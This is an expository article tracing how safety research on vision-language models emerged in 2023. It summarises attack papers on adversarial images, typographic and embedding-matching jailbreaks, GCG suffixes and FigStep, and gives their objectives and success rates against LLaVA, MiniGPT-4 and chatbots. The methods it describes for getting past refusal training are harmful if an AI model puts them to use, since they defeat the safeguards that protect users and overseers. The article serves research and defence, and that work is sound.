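# How Safety Research on Vision-Language Models Emerged and Parted from Text-Only Alignment Work

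## What are vision-language models, and what did safety research look like before them?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. A user can show it a photograph of a meal and ask for the recipe, or a sketch of a web page and ask for the code. Much of the early safety research on VLMs used two open models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which both appeared in April 2023. LLaVA came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University, and MiniGPT-4 came from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. OpenAI had shown image input in GPT-4 shortly before, but had not disclosed how it worked.

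Researchers working on VLM safety inherited methods from several older fields. Language-model researchers had been training chatbots to decline harmful requests. Computer vision researchers had spent a decade altering images to make classifiers mislabel them, and others had studied hateful posts and prejudice in training data. These groups used different tests and meant different things by "alignment".

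### How a 2023 model turns an image into an answer

A typical VLM of 2023 consists of an image encoder, a projection and a language model. The image encoder often came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on captioned images. *Exploiting LMM-based knowledge for image classification tasks* (2024) summarises the training task as predicting which of the possible pairings of image and text actually occurred. The encoders therefore learn to turn a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" into similar lists of numbers. Builders of VLMs keep only CLIP's image encoder.

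A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding. The encoder's numbers are not in that format, so something has to convert them. For LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output for the image, $W$ is the matrix adjusted in training, and $H_v$ is a sequence of vectors, each the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives this sequence alongside the embeddings of the user's question and processes both in the same way. It then generates its answer one token at a time, based on the image, the question and the answer so far. Liu and colleagues used Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, as the language model.

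LLaVA's training had two stages. The first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$ on 595,000 captioned images, so that the language model could produce the caption from the converted image. The second trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images, with answers. Text-only GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and the coordinates of objects in the images. They comprised 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. All three categories teach the model to answer, and there is no separate category for requests it should decline.

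Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-4*, kept both the image encoder and Vicuna frozen and trained only a linear layer between them. This took ten hours on four graphics processors, using about 5 million image-text pairs. The resulting model repeated itself and produced sentence fragments, so they trained it further on 3,500 cleaned-up image descriptions, which took seven minutes on one processor. In their own test of 100 requests (explaining a meme, or writing a recipe, an advertisement or a poem for a picture), MiniGPT-4 satisfied 65, while BLIP-2, an earlier model with a less powerful language model, satisfied 5. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger language model.

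Other designs existed, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, which connects image and text through extra attention layers. But *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes projection into the word-embedding space as the normal solution, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as a minimal template. This recipe was practical for safety research because a university group could build a VLM in a day or so and publish its weights. Anyone could then study attacks in a white-box setting, with access to the weights, or in a black-box setting, with access only to the answers. The recipe also meant that any ability LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 had to decline requests came from Vicuna, which had learned it from text.

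### Teaching text models to refuse

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why developers do not offer the model to users in that state. It follows instructions badly, probably because web text contains few instructions paired with answers, and it reproduces the prejudice and profanity of that text. Developers therefore train it further. Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating. OpenAI used both methods in developing ChatGPT from GPT-3.

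Language-model researchers use "alignment" to mean training a model to behave as its makers or users intend. They usually described the intended behavior as "helpful and harmless". These goals conflict when someone asks for help with something harmful, and in that case the developer wants the model to refuse.

Developers looked for gaps in these refusals by red teaming, in which testers try to get the model to give forbidden answers. Users of ChatGPT were soon doing much the same for their own purposes. Carlini and colleagues recall that one early trick was to pose as a researcher on language-model harms who needed samples of what a model should not write. There were many such anecdotes, but they were hard to study scientifically.

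A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by placing instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that a jailbreak needs no disguise, whereas a third party may have to work under tighter constraints. Either attack can use an image.

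The standard measure of both is the attack success rate (ASR), which for jailbreaks is the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests in the test}}$$

A model that gives harmful answers to 30 of 200 such requests has an ASR of 15%. That figure depends on what researchers count as a harmful answer. Carlini and colleagues used harmless test conversations and counted a success whenever a chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the output. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of LLaVA with images and judged by hand whether it had made a reasonable effort to comply with each of 100 harmful requests. The percentages in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

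In mid-2023, automated text attacks did poorly at making trained chatbots produce toxic words. Carlini and colleagues tested two existing attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens after the user's question. The better attack succeeded in 84% of cases against GPT-2, which was not trained as a chatbot, and in 61% against a chat version of LLaMA without alignment training, but in only 8% against Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues warned against treating this as evidence of safety, because the attacks also failed in cases where they had made sure that a working input existed. Text is hard to attack partly because the usual optimisation methods rely on small, gradual changes, and an attacker can only replace one token with another.

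### Adversarial images since 2013

Pixels do allow small steps. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the network $f$ assign a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

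For every image they tried, in all the networks they studied, Szegedy and colleagues found a small change that made the network misclassify the image. The altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. In one series, the classifier AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Adversarial examples also transfer, so those built on one network often fool another. In a test with handwritten digits, examples built on one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% in a second network, which made no errors when the digits were altered with stronger random noise instead.

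Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied a much faster method and a theory of why it works. Ordinary training relies on the gradient: for every weight in the network, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, does the same calculation for the pixels, and moves each pixel in the direction that raises the error. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step:

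$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ measures the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and $\eta$ is the change that the attacker adds. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the changes all push the output in the same direction and together shift it by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed. In the best-known example, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, a network classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint to see. It remained open whether linearity fully explains such errors, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists several later attempts to explain them.

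*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported faint patterns that each fool a classifier on most natural images, so an attacker does not have to calculate a new one for each picture. These patterns also work well across different networks.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Photographs proved harder to defend. The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly after an attacker has changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on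 clean pictures and 0.0% under attack, while a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack.

Bailey and colleagues cite the slow progress since then as a warning. The best score rose from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023, a gain of 4.81 points over almost three years and hundreds of papers. They argue that if adversarial images are as hard to stop in VLMs, the problem could stay unsolved for years. In April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench, from 2024, was at 73.71%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 robust models in this category, none newer than 2024. The lack of progress since 2024 may partly reflect fading interest in an old benchmark, as well as its difficulty.

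The 73.71% comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network on 300 million synthetic pictures. Extrapolating from many smaller training runs, they predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. People did no better in a small test, because about one attacked picture in ten no longer fits its original label. Measured against that ceiling, the network falls roughly 16 points short, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing the gap with existing methods would take about $10^{30}$ computing operations. Robust models are also less accurate on clean pictures. By Bunzel's count, the 98 robust models are on average 12 points worse than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points worse than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

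Carlini and colleagues distinguish between researchers who study adversarial examples to stop real attackers, such as people evading a content filter, and those who study them to learn how badly a system can behave in the worst case. In both kinds of work, the failure was usually a wrong label. VLM safety research used the same optimisation to make a model produce a harmful sentence instead, and several groups did this within months of LLaVA's release.

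### Harmful content and bias

Other researchers studied what pictures show instead of altering their pixels. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined individual units inside CLIP and found many that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. This breadth also exposes CLIP to what Goh and colleagues called typographic attacks. When the word "iPod" appeared eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A handwritten note stuck to an apple had the same effect, so the attacker needs neither gradients nor the model's weights. OpenAI's companion article, *multimodal neurons*, presents this as a kind of attack that probably would not have worked on earlier systems. However, CLIP chooses only among labels the experimenter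 supplies, and better-worded labels made the error much rarer, which suggests that the encoder registers both the object and the writing.

The same study found units that tied terrorism to Islam and immigration to Mexico. OpenAI's original paper on CLIP had already included a bias test in which the model could attach crime-related and non-human labels to photographs of faces, and its errors varied by race, gender and age. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe audited LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and found pornography, depictions of rape and ethnic slurs. Zhu and colleagues later drew some of MiniGPT-4's training images from LAION. This kind of work examines what a model absorbs from its data and how it treats groups of people, and it doesn't involve an adversary.

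Content moderation produced the test that most resembles later VLM benchmarks. In May 2020 Facebook AI opened *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, a competition to tell hateful memes from harmless ones, with more than 10,000 newly made examples. A picture can change the meaning of a meme's text. For example, "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own but an insult over a picture of a skunk. To stop classifiers from relying on the words alone, the organisers added what they called benign confounders, which were versions of hateful memes made harmless by a minimal replacement of the image or the text. A classifier that uses only the text gives the same label to the skunk meme and to a harmless version with a different picture, so it gets one of them wrong.

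According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), 40% of the items in the original test set were hateful only through the combination of image and text, and another 10% through one of the two alone. Confounders made up a further 40%, and the rest were random harmless memes, so always guessing the same label would score about 50%. For a later set, the organisers picked 140 confounders because a model called VisualBERT had failed on them. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that the best methods at the outset reached 64.73%, well below people. The entry it describes came third among 3,173 participants.

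Researchers were still using these memes five years later, when *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) tested one of OpenAI's VLMs on them. The challenge differs from a jailbreak test in an important way, because the model is moderating harmful content that a person posted rather than writing harmful content itself. But the concern behind the confounders, that a test item might not need its image, arose again with safety benchmarks for VLMs.

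### Two meanings of "alignment"

In vision papers, "alignment" usually means image-text matching, or training that brings images and their descriptions to similar internal representations. *M-FLAG* (2023), a paper on medical images, has an "alignment loss" that measures the squared distance between the embeddings of an image and its text, not whether the model does what people intend. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still uses the word in the matching sense, applying it to LLaVA's encoder and language model.

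Some papers use "alignment" in both senses. Liu and colleagues begin by hoping for an assistant "aligned with human intent", and a few pages later call the first training stage, which changes only the matrix $W$, "feature alignment". Zhu and colleagues' "alignment dataset" consists of the 3,500 image descriptions, but they compare training on it to the process that turned GPT-3 into a model that does what users want, which brings their use of the word closer to the sense of matching human intent.

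The word "misalignment" is no clearer. In the language-model sense, a misaligned model is one that behaves against its makers' or users' intentions. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) uses "misalign" for a poor fit between image and text that leads a VLM to describe things that are not there. It does so in discussing LLaVA-RLHF, a model whose makers used RLHF to address this fault. Ye and colleagues, in a single paragraph, blame both "misalignment" between the vision and language modules and the loss of "safety alignment". *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a class of attacks under "modality misalignment". In the title of Bartoldson and colleagues' paper, "human-alignment" refers to how far people and networks agree on attacked pictures.

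Using "alignment" only for intended behaviour and "image-text matching" for the other sense removes the ambiguity in prose, but it does not help anyone searching a database. A full-text search for "alignment" and "vision-language" returns *M-FLAG*, which has nothing to do with safety. The same search in abstracts misses *Image Hijacks*, whose abstract uses the term "safety training" instead. "Jailbreak" had no older use in computer vision, but searching abstracts for it misses both *Image Hijacks* and the paper by Carlini and colleagues.

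## How did research on attacks through images begin in 2023?

Between late May and late July 2023, five research groups published attacks that shaped later work on VLM safety. Four attacked open VLMs through images, and one attacked chatbots through text. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 had come out in April, so researchers had models to test before OpenAI and Google opened their announced image input to the public. In May the aim was still to make a model misdescribe a picture, a familiar aim in computer vision. By the end of June, two groups were using images to get past refusals, and both presented their results as evidence about alignment in general.

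### May: making a VLM misdescribe a picture

On 26 May 2023, Zhao, Pang and colleagues released *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, in which they tried to make VLMs give answers chosen by the attacker. Researchers had been attacking captioning systems with altered images since at least 2017, but most of that work concerned older designs, and much of it assumed access to the weights or counted any wrong answer as a success. Under Zhao and colleagues' stricter conditions, the attacker had only black-box access to the VLM, could not change the user's question, and could alter each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

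Their procedure begins with a target sentence, such as a description of an astronaut riding a horse on the moon, which an image generator turns into a picture. The attacker then alters an unrelated photograph until a public encoder such as CLIP converts it into nearly the same numbers as the picture. This takes less than a second. Many VLMs contain CLIP or a similar encoder, so they may process the photograph as if it were the picture, although a person sees no change in the photograph. The attacker then refines the photograph by showing the VLM many slightly different versions, comparing each answer with the target sentence, and using the comparisons to estimate how to change the pixels.

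In the main test, the VLM described the image, and CLIP's text encoder was used to measure how similar the description was to the target sentence. With unaltered photographs, MiniGPT-4 had an average score of 0.417. Matching the photograph to the drawing raised this to 0.522, and the refinement raised it to 0.614. For LLaVA, the corresponding scores were 0.388, 0.400 and 0.542, so nearly all of the increase came from the refinement. These are similarity scores, not success rates, so we cannot infer from them how often a user would have received the false description.

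Users in the experiment asked ordinary questions, not ones meant to test refusals, and the harm was a wrong answer, much as with the misclassified panda. But Zhao and colleagues concluded more broadly that a multimodal system's robustness depends heavily on its most vulnerable kind of input. They pointed out that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4's image input over safety concerns, while nobody had thoroughly examined the worst-case behaviour of the open models. They also worried that an attacker might use a picture to get past a safety check in models that control robots or call other software.

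### June: one image against many harmful requests

On 22 June, a group at Princeton and Stanford turned the same kind of optimisation against refusals. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, searched for a single image that would make a VLM more willing to write harmful text of any kind:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x \in B} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

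Here $y_1$ to $y_{66}$ are 66 derogatory sentences, $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y_i$ given image $x$, and $B$ is the set of images the attacker may use. Minimising this sum maximises the product of the 66 probabilities. Qi and colleagues got the sentences from the original LLaMA, which had no safety training. Forty-nine of the sentences attack a gender or a race, and 17 attack humanity as a whole.

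The objective contains no request from a user. Qi and colleagues combined the image with harmful requests only after they had found it. They took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task by optimising its input while leaving its weights unchanged. They reasoned that if a few examples and a well-chosen input can adapt a model to a useful task, the same method might adapt it to harmful writing.

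They attacked three VLMs in a white-box setting. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna, which had learned to refuse from training on ChatGPT conversations. The third was a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained more thoroughly, using RLHF and red-teaming data. Meta didn't release LLaMA-2 until July, so the results for this model come from the paper's August revision.

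The main test used MiniGPT-4 and 40 harmful instructions in four categories. Qi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each instruction and checked by hand whether the model had produced the harmful content. They compared a harmless picture of a panda with adversarial versions of it, an image they could change without limit, and optimised text. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for each.

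| Input alongside the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless panda | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Panda, pixels changed by at most 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial image without a limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The unlimited image raised identity attacks from 26.2% to 78.5%, which is perhaps unsurprising because most of the 66 sentences were identity attacks. It also raised answers about violence and crime from 50.1% to 84.0%, and disinformation from 48.9% to 91.1%, although Qi and colleagues had not optimised for either. The same image worked for all 40 instructions, so an attacker could post it online for people with no technical knowledge to use.

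The baselines also show that the target's refusals were weak. Without any attack, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to about half of the requests concerning violence, crime and disinformation, so it was only loosely "aligned", the term the paper's title uses for such models. The attack still had a large effect on the refusals that did exist. In the violence and crime category, the image cut the share of harmless answers from 49.9% to 16.0%, a drop of about two thirds. In the identity attack category, the drop was about 70%.

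The LLaMA-2 version of LLaVA is better evidence that the attack also works on a well-trained model. Qi and colleagues gave the models 1,225 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that tends to provoke toxic continuations, and used an automatic classifier to judge the output. With a harmless image, the classifier flagged 9.2% of LLaVA's continuations as toxic, compared with 34.8% for MiniGPT-4. An adversarial image raised these figures to 52.3% and 67.2%. LLaVA's much lower initial rate did not prevent the attack, although the test measures toxic language and not whether the model helps with a harmful request.

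### Text as the weaker route

To compare images with text, Qi and colleagues replaced the image with 32 text tokens, the number an image takes up in MiniGPT-4. They optimised these tokens for the same 66 sentences using AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020. This took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, yet it made the sentences less probable than even the faintest adversarial image did. The text raised the rate of harmful answers in three of the four categories, though by less than the unlimited image did. In the fourth, violence and crime, the rate fell to 24.0%, lower than without an attack, perhaps because a string of nonsense can just as easily derail an answer as make it harmful.

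A rough count shows how much more room an image gives an attacker. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel and 256 possible levels for each, and 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow far fewer combinations:

$$256^{3 \times 224 \times 224} \approx 10^{362507} \qquad \text{against} \qquad (10^4)^{32} = 10^{128}$$

A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make an attack easy. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that images must be easier to attack than text, and that better search methods for text might narrow the gap.

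Qi and colleagues found that one defence, DiffPure, helped. It adds noise to an incoming image and then uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to restore a clean picture. For the adversarial image with no limit on its changes, this cut MiniGPT-4's toxic continuations from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, depending on the amount of noise, roughly the rate without an attack. It helped less against the faintest adversarial image, where the rate fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the defence out. Qi and colleagues had little hope for adversarial training, partly because of the computation it needs at this scale. It also usually assumes small changes and a fixed set of labels, but a user who wants to jailbreak a model has no need to hide the changes, and the model's answers are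 open-ended.

Their conclusion went beyond VLMs. They asked how anyone could achieve alignment in an adversarial environment without first solving adversarial examples, which researchers had failed to do in ten years. In response to a proposal that the European Union's AI Act promote methods such as RLHF, they also told policymakers that RLHF on text does not automatically protect a model that takes other inputs. OpenAI cited the paper later that year in its system card for GPT-4V, a public report on the risks of GPT-4 with image input.

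### June: a conjecture about text

Carlini and colleagues published their study a few days after the first version of this paper. They were studying language models in general and turned to images because text attacks had been inconclusive. The better of two existing text attacks made Vicuna produce toxic words in only 8% of cases, or 6% when the adversarial tokens came before the user's question instead of after it. With the tokens in that earlier position, however, the same attack succeeded in 2% of cases against the chat version of LLaMA, which had no alignment training. A low success rate was therefore weak evidence that alignment had worked.

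Either Vicuna was robust, or the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would break it. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They looked for passages that a model nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, it almost always writes "Obama", whatever comes before. They then used brute force to try up to a million different preceding texts, and recorded the rare ones that produced another continuation. If there is an opening bracket before "Barack", for instance, the model may close the bracket instead. An attack passes the test if it finds any preceding text that produces the rare continuation. Since the brute-force search has already found one, any failure is due to a weakness in the attack.

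Both attacks failed most of the time. ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA passed 3.1%. Given ten times as many tokens as the known solution, they passed 30.6% and 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. They argued that attacks which fail on such an easy target are unlikely to do better on an aligned chatbot. The rare continuations were harmless, so the tests showed that the search methods were weak, but not that any input could make Vicuna produce harmful text.

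To attack models through images, Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and optimised the pixels so that the model's answer would begin with a chosen harmful phrase. They did not need to specify the rest, because a model that starts with harmful text usually continues with more of it. The attack succeeded every time on all four open VLMs they tested, which were LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter. The gap between 8% and 100% partly reflects their lenient measure of success. It does not come from a change of test material, because they drew the toxic phrases and harmless conversations from the same collections as in the text experiments.

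The attacks also needed only small changes to the images, although Carlini and colleagues had set almost no limit on their size. The average change, measured as a distance across all pixels, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models. The researchers did not know why LLaVA was so much easier to attack than models with a similar design. In a separate example, MiniGPT-4 refused to explain how to get away with murder when given an ordinary noise image, but complied when given an adversarial one. Its advice was poor, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited ability rather than any remaining caution.

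Attacks through images provide evidence about models that only read text. A VLM's language model receives an image as vectors in the format of word embeddings, so the successful images prove that some sequences of such vectors make it produce harmful output. The evidence is particularly direct for MiniGPT-4. Its builders left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added images, so the vectors got past safety training that was still in place.

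Text also reaches the model as vectors, but each vector must be the embedding of a token in the vocabulary. The vectors from an adversarial image generally don't match any token, so there may be no text with the same effect. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better method of optimising text might also make an aligned language model produce harmful output. Their reasons were that language models are vulnerable to vectors that an attacker can optimise freely, and that existing text attacks miss solutions that are known to exist.

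Carlini and colleagues said they were more interested in the worst case than in any particular attacker. They wrote that if sufficiently advanced models must be aligned to prevent an existential catastrophe, as some alignment researchers believe, a single successful attack on such a model would be devastating. They said they wanted to improve how defences are evaluated, and compared this to cryptography, where nobody can design a secure cipher without knowing how people break ciphers.

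### July: harmless words with a matched image

The attacks of June on refusals required the weights of the whole VLM, because the attacker had to trace the effect of each pixel through to the final answer. On 26 July a group at the University of California, Riverside, published an attack that needs only the image encoder. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, divided a harmful request into two parts. The text asks a vague question about whatever the picture shows, and the picture supplies the forbidden subject. To hide that subject from people and filters, they optimise a harmless-looking image so that CLIP converts it into nearly the same numbers as a harmful one:

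$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x \in B} \lVert H_{harm} - I(x) \rVert_2$$

$I$ is CLIP's image encoder and $H_{harm}$ is its output for the harmful target. The formula does not include the language model. LLaVA's language model receives only CLIP's output for an image, so the two images give it the same input if their encodings match. The images and vague questions can also be used in different combinations.

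Shayegani and colleagues tested four kinds of target on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2: a harmful word encoded as text, a picture of the written word, a picture of the object, and a picture with both. They made 6,400 queries across eight categories such as violence, self-harm and harassment, and three volunteers who had not seen the inputs judged the answers. The attack succeeded in 87.0% of cases on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2 when the target picture showed both the word and the object. It did almost as well with pictures of the word or the object alone, but succeeded in less than 1% of cases on both models when the target was the word encoded as text.

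This last result serves as a control, showing that the vague questions alone did not produce harmful answers. Shayegani and colleagues attribute it to a gap between images and text inside CLIP. Even after training, the two kinds of input occupy separate regions, so an image that CLIP places near a word lies far from any real picture, and the rest of the VLM cannot interpret it. Zhao and colleagues had seen a milder form of this effect in May. When they matched a photograph directly to the target sentence, MiniGPT-4's similarity score rose only from 0.417 to 0.443, compared with 0.522 when they matched it to a drawing.

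LLaMA-Adapter V2's lower rate may reflect its weaker understanding of images rather than greater safety. A VLM that does not recognise a dangerous object cannot answer questions about it. Shayegani and colleagues concluded that developers have to align the whole model, not just its handling of text. They left open whether aligning each kind of input separately would be enough, since an attacker could still combine a harmless sentence with a harmless-looking picture.

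In the summer of 2023, other groups used images to insert a third party's instructions into a VLM's input or to control the model's behaviour more generally, as Bailey and colleagues did with image hijacks.

### July: the suffix attack

In late July came the stronger text attack that Carlini and colleagues had conjectured. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, cite the failed text attacks of that study as their starting point. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's harmful request as it is and adds a string of tokens after it. It optimises this suffix so that the model's answer begins with a phrase agreeing to the request. In symbols, it minimises the loss

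$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^*_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^*_{n+1:n+H}$ is the desired opening of $H$ tokens. As with the images, the attacker controls only the beginning of the answer and relies on the model to continue.

Zou and colleagues took this objective partly from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand and partly from the image attacks of Carlini and colleagues, where fixing the first token of the answer had often been enough. Fixing only the first token was too loose for text, because a suffix could make the model agree by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. Zou and colleagues therefore chose an opening that repeats the harmful request.

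At each step, GCG uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most at every position in the suffix. These estimates are unreliable because gradients predict the effects of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore takes a random sample of the promising replacements across all positions, calculates the actual loss for each, and keeps the best one before starting again. AutoPrompt works in almost the same way, but considers replacements at only one position per step. To find a suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for 25 of them, and they can also add up the losses of several models.

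They compared the two methods with suffixes of 20 tokens, fewer than the 30 that Carlini and colleagues had allowed. In one test, the model had to reproduce an exact harmful string. In the others, any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request counted as a success. These tests used either a new suffix for each request or a single suffix for 100 requests that had not been used to optimise it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

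| Test | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Vicuna: GCG | LLaMA-2-Chat: AutoPrompt | LLaMA-2-Chat: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| New suffix for each request | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| One suffix for 100 new requests | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

The exact strings are closest to the toxic phrases of Carlini and colleagues, and the results on them confirm the conjecture most clearly. GBDA, which had almost always failed in the June study, produced none of them, while GCG produced 88% on Vicuna and 57% on LLaMA-2-Chat. Suffixes optimised on open models also had some success against commercial chatbots. When the attacker could try several suffixes, success rates ranged from 86.6% on GPT-3.5 to 2.1% on Claude 2.

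Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture about a month after it appeared, so they had probably begun their work before reading it. The July version of their paper had four authors. By December, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who had both worked on the June study, had joined as authors.

### Why the image attacks came first

The first optimised attacks that reliably broke models trained to refuse appeared in June 2023, and they used images. A comparably strong text attack followed in July. People had been writing jailbreaks for ChatGPT by hand since its release, and researchers had optimised text to make GPT-2 produce toxic output as early as 2019, though GPT-2 had no safety training.

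One reason is that methods for attacking images already existed. Qi and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard computer vision method that changes an image in small gradient steps while keeping it within a permitted range. Text had no equally dependable method. Zou and colleagues noted that optimising a language model's input vectors directly is a fairly trivial attack. But an attacker cannot turn those vectors back into words, and public chatbots accept only words. With a VLM, an attacker can adjust the pixels of an input image almost freely.

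The table suggests another reason. AutoPrompt, a search method that was already three years old, got Vicuna to comply with 95% of individual requests when it used the objective of Zou and colleagues, so their new search method, GCG, added little on this model. Qi and colleagues had used AutoPrompt in June on a larger Vicuna and found it much weaker than their images, but they had optimised it to elicit 66 derogatory sentences rather than to make the model agree to a request. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the choice of objective probably explains some of the apparent weakness of text in June. GCG made a larger difference on LLaMA-2-Chat and in eliciting exact strings.

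Zou and colleagues suspected that nobody had done this before because researchers who attacked language systems were still thinking of text classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to preserve the meaning of the text, since a string of nonsense that changes the label proves very little. With a chatbot that should never give certain answers, any input that produces one counts as a failure. Models for which eliciting such answers was a sensible goal had only recently appeared.

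In June, alignment researchers used images to show that a model could refuse ordinary requests and still produce almost anything under a deliberate attack, which they could not yet show with text. Zou and colleagues extended the argument in July by asking what would happen if language models proved as hard to defend as image classifiers. Developers almost never use the best defences against adversarial images, because they are slow, reduce accuracy and protect only against narrowly defined attacks. If the same were true of chatbots, training a capable model first and repairing its behaviour afterwards might be the wrong approach.

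Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, later used the link between image and text attacks as a method. They constructed text jailbreaks from their image attack, and report that this was more efficient than the best text attacks of the time. Text attacks still did not become as convenient as image attacks. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, describe GCG's suffixes as incoherent strings that existing defences easily detect, and see limited practical impact from such attacks despite years of research. In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues still explain the danger of image input much as Qi and colleagues did, as a continuous, high-dimensional weak point in a system that otherwise reads discrete text.

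## Why did refusals learned from text fail on images?

The image attacks of mid-2023 mostly relied on pixels optimised using the weights of a VLM or its image encoder. In November, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), based mainly at Tsinghua University, introduced an attack without this optimisation in *FigStep*. They printed harmful requests in black letters on a white background and showed the images to VLMs, which answered many requests that they refused as text.

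An optimised image exploits a weakness that neural networks had long before anyone trained them to refuse. A picture of a sentence, by contrast, produces a harmful answer only if the VLM reads it correctly. This attack therefore raised the more specific question of why a safety-trained model would refuse a request written as text but answer the same request shown as an image, when it understands both.

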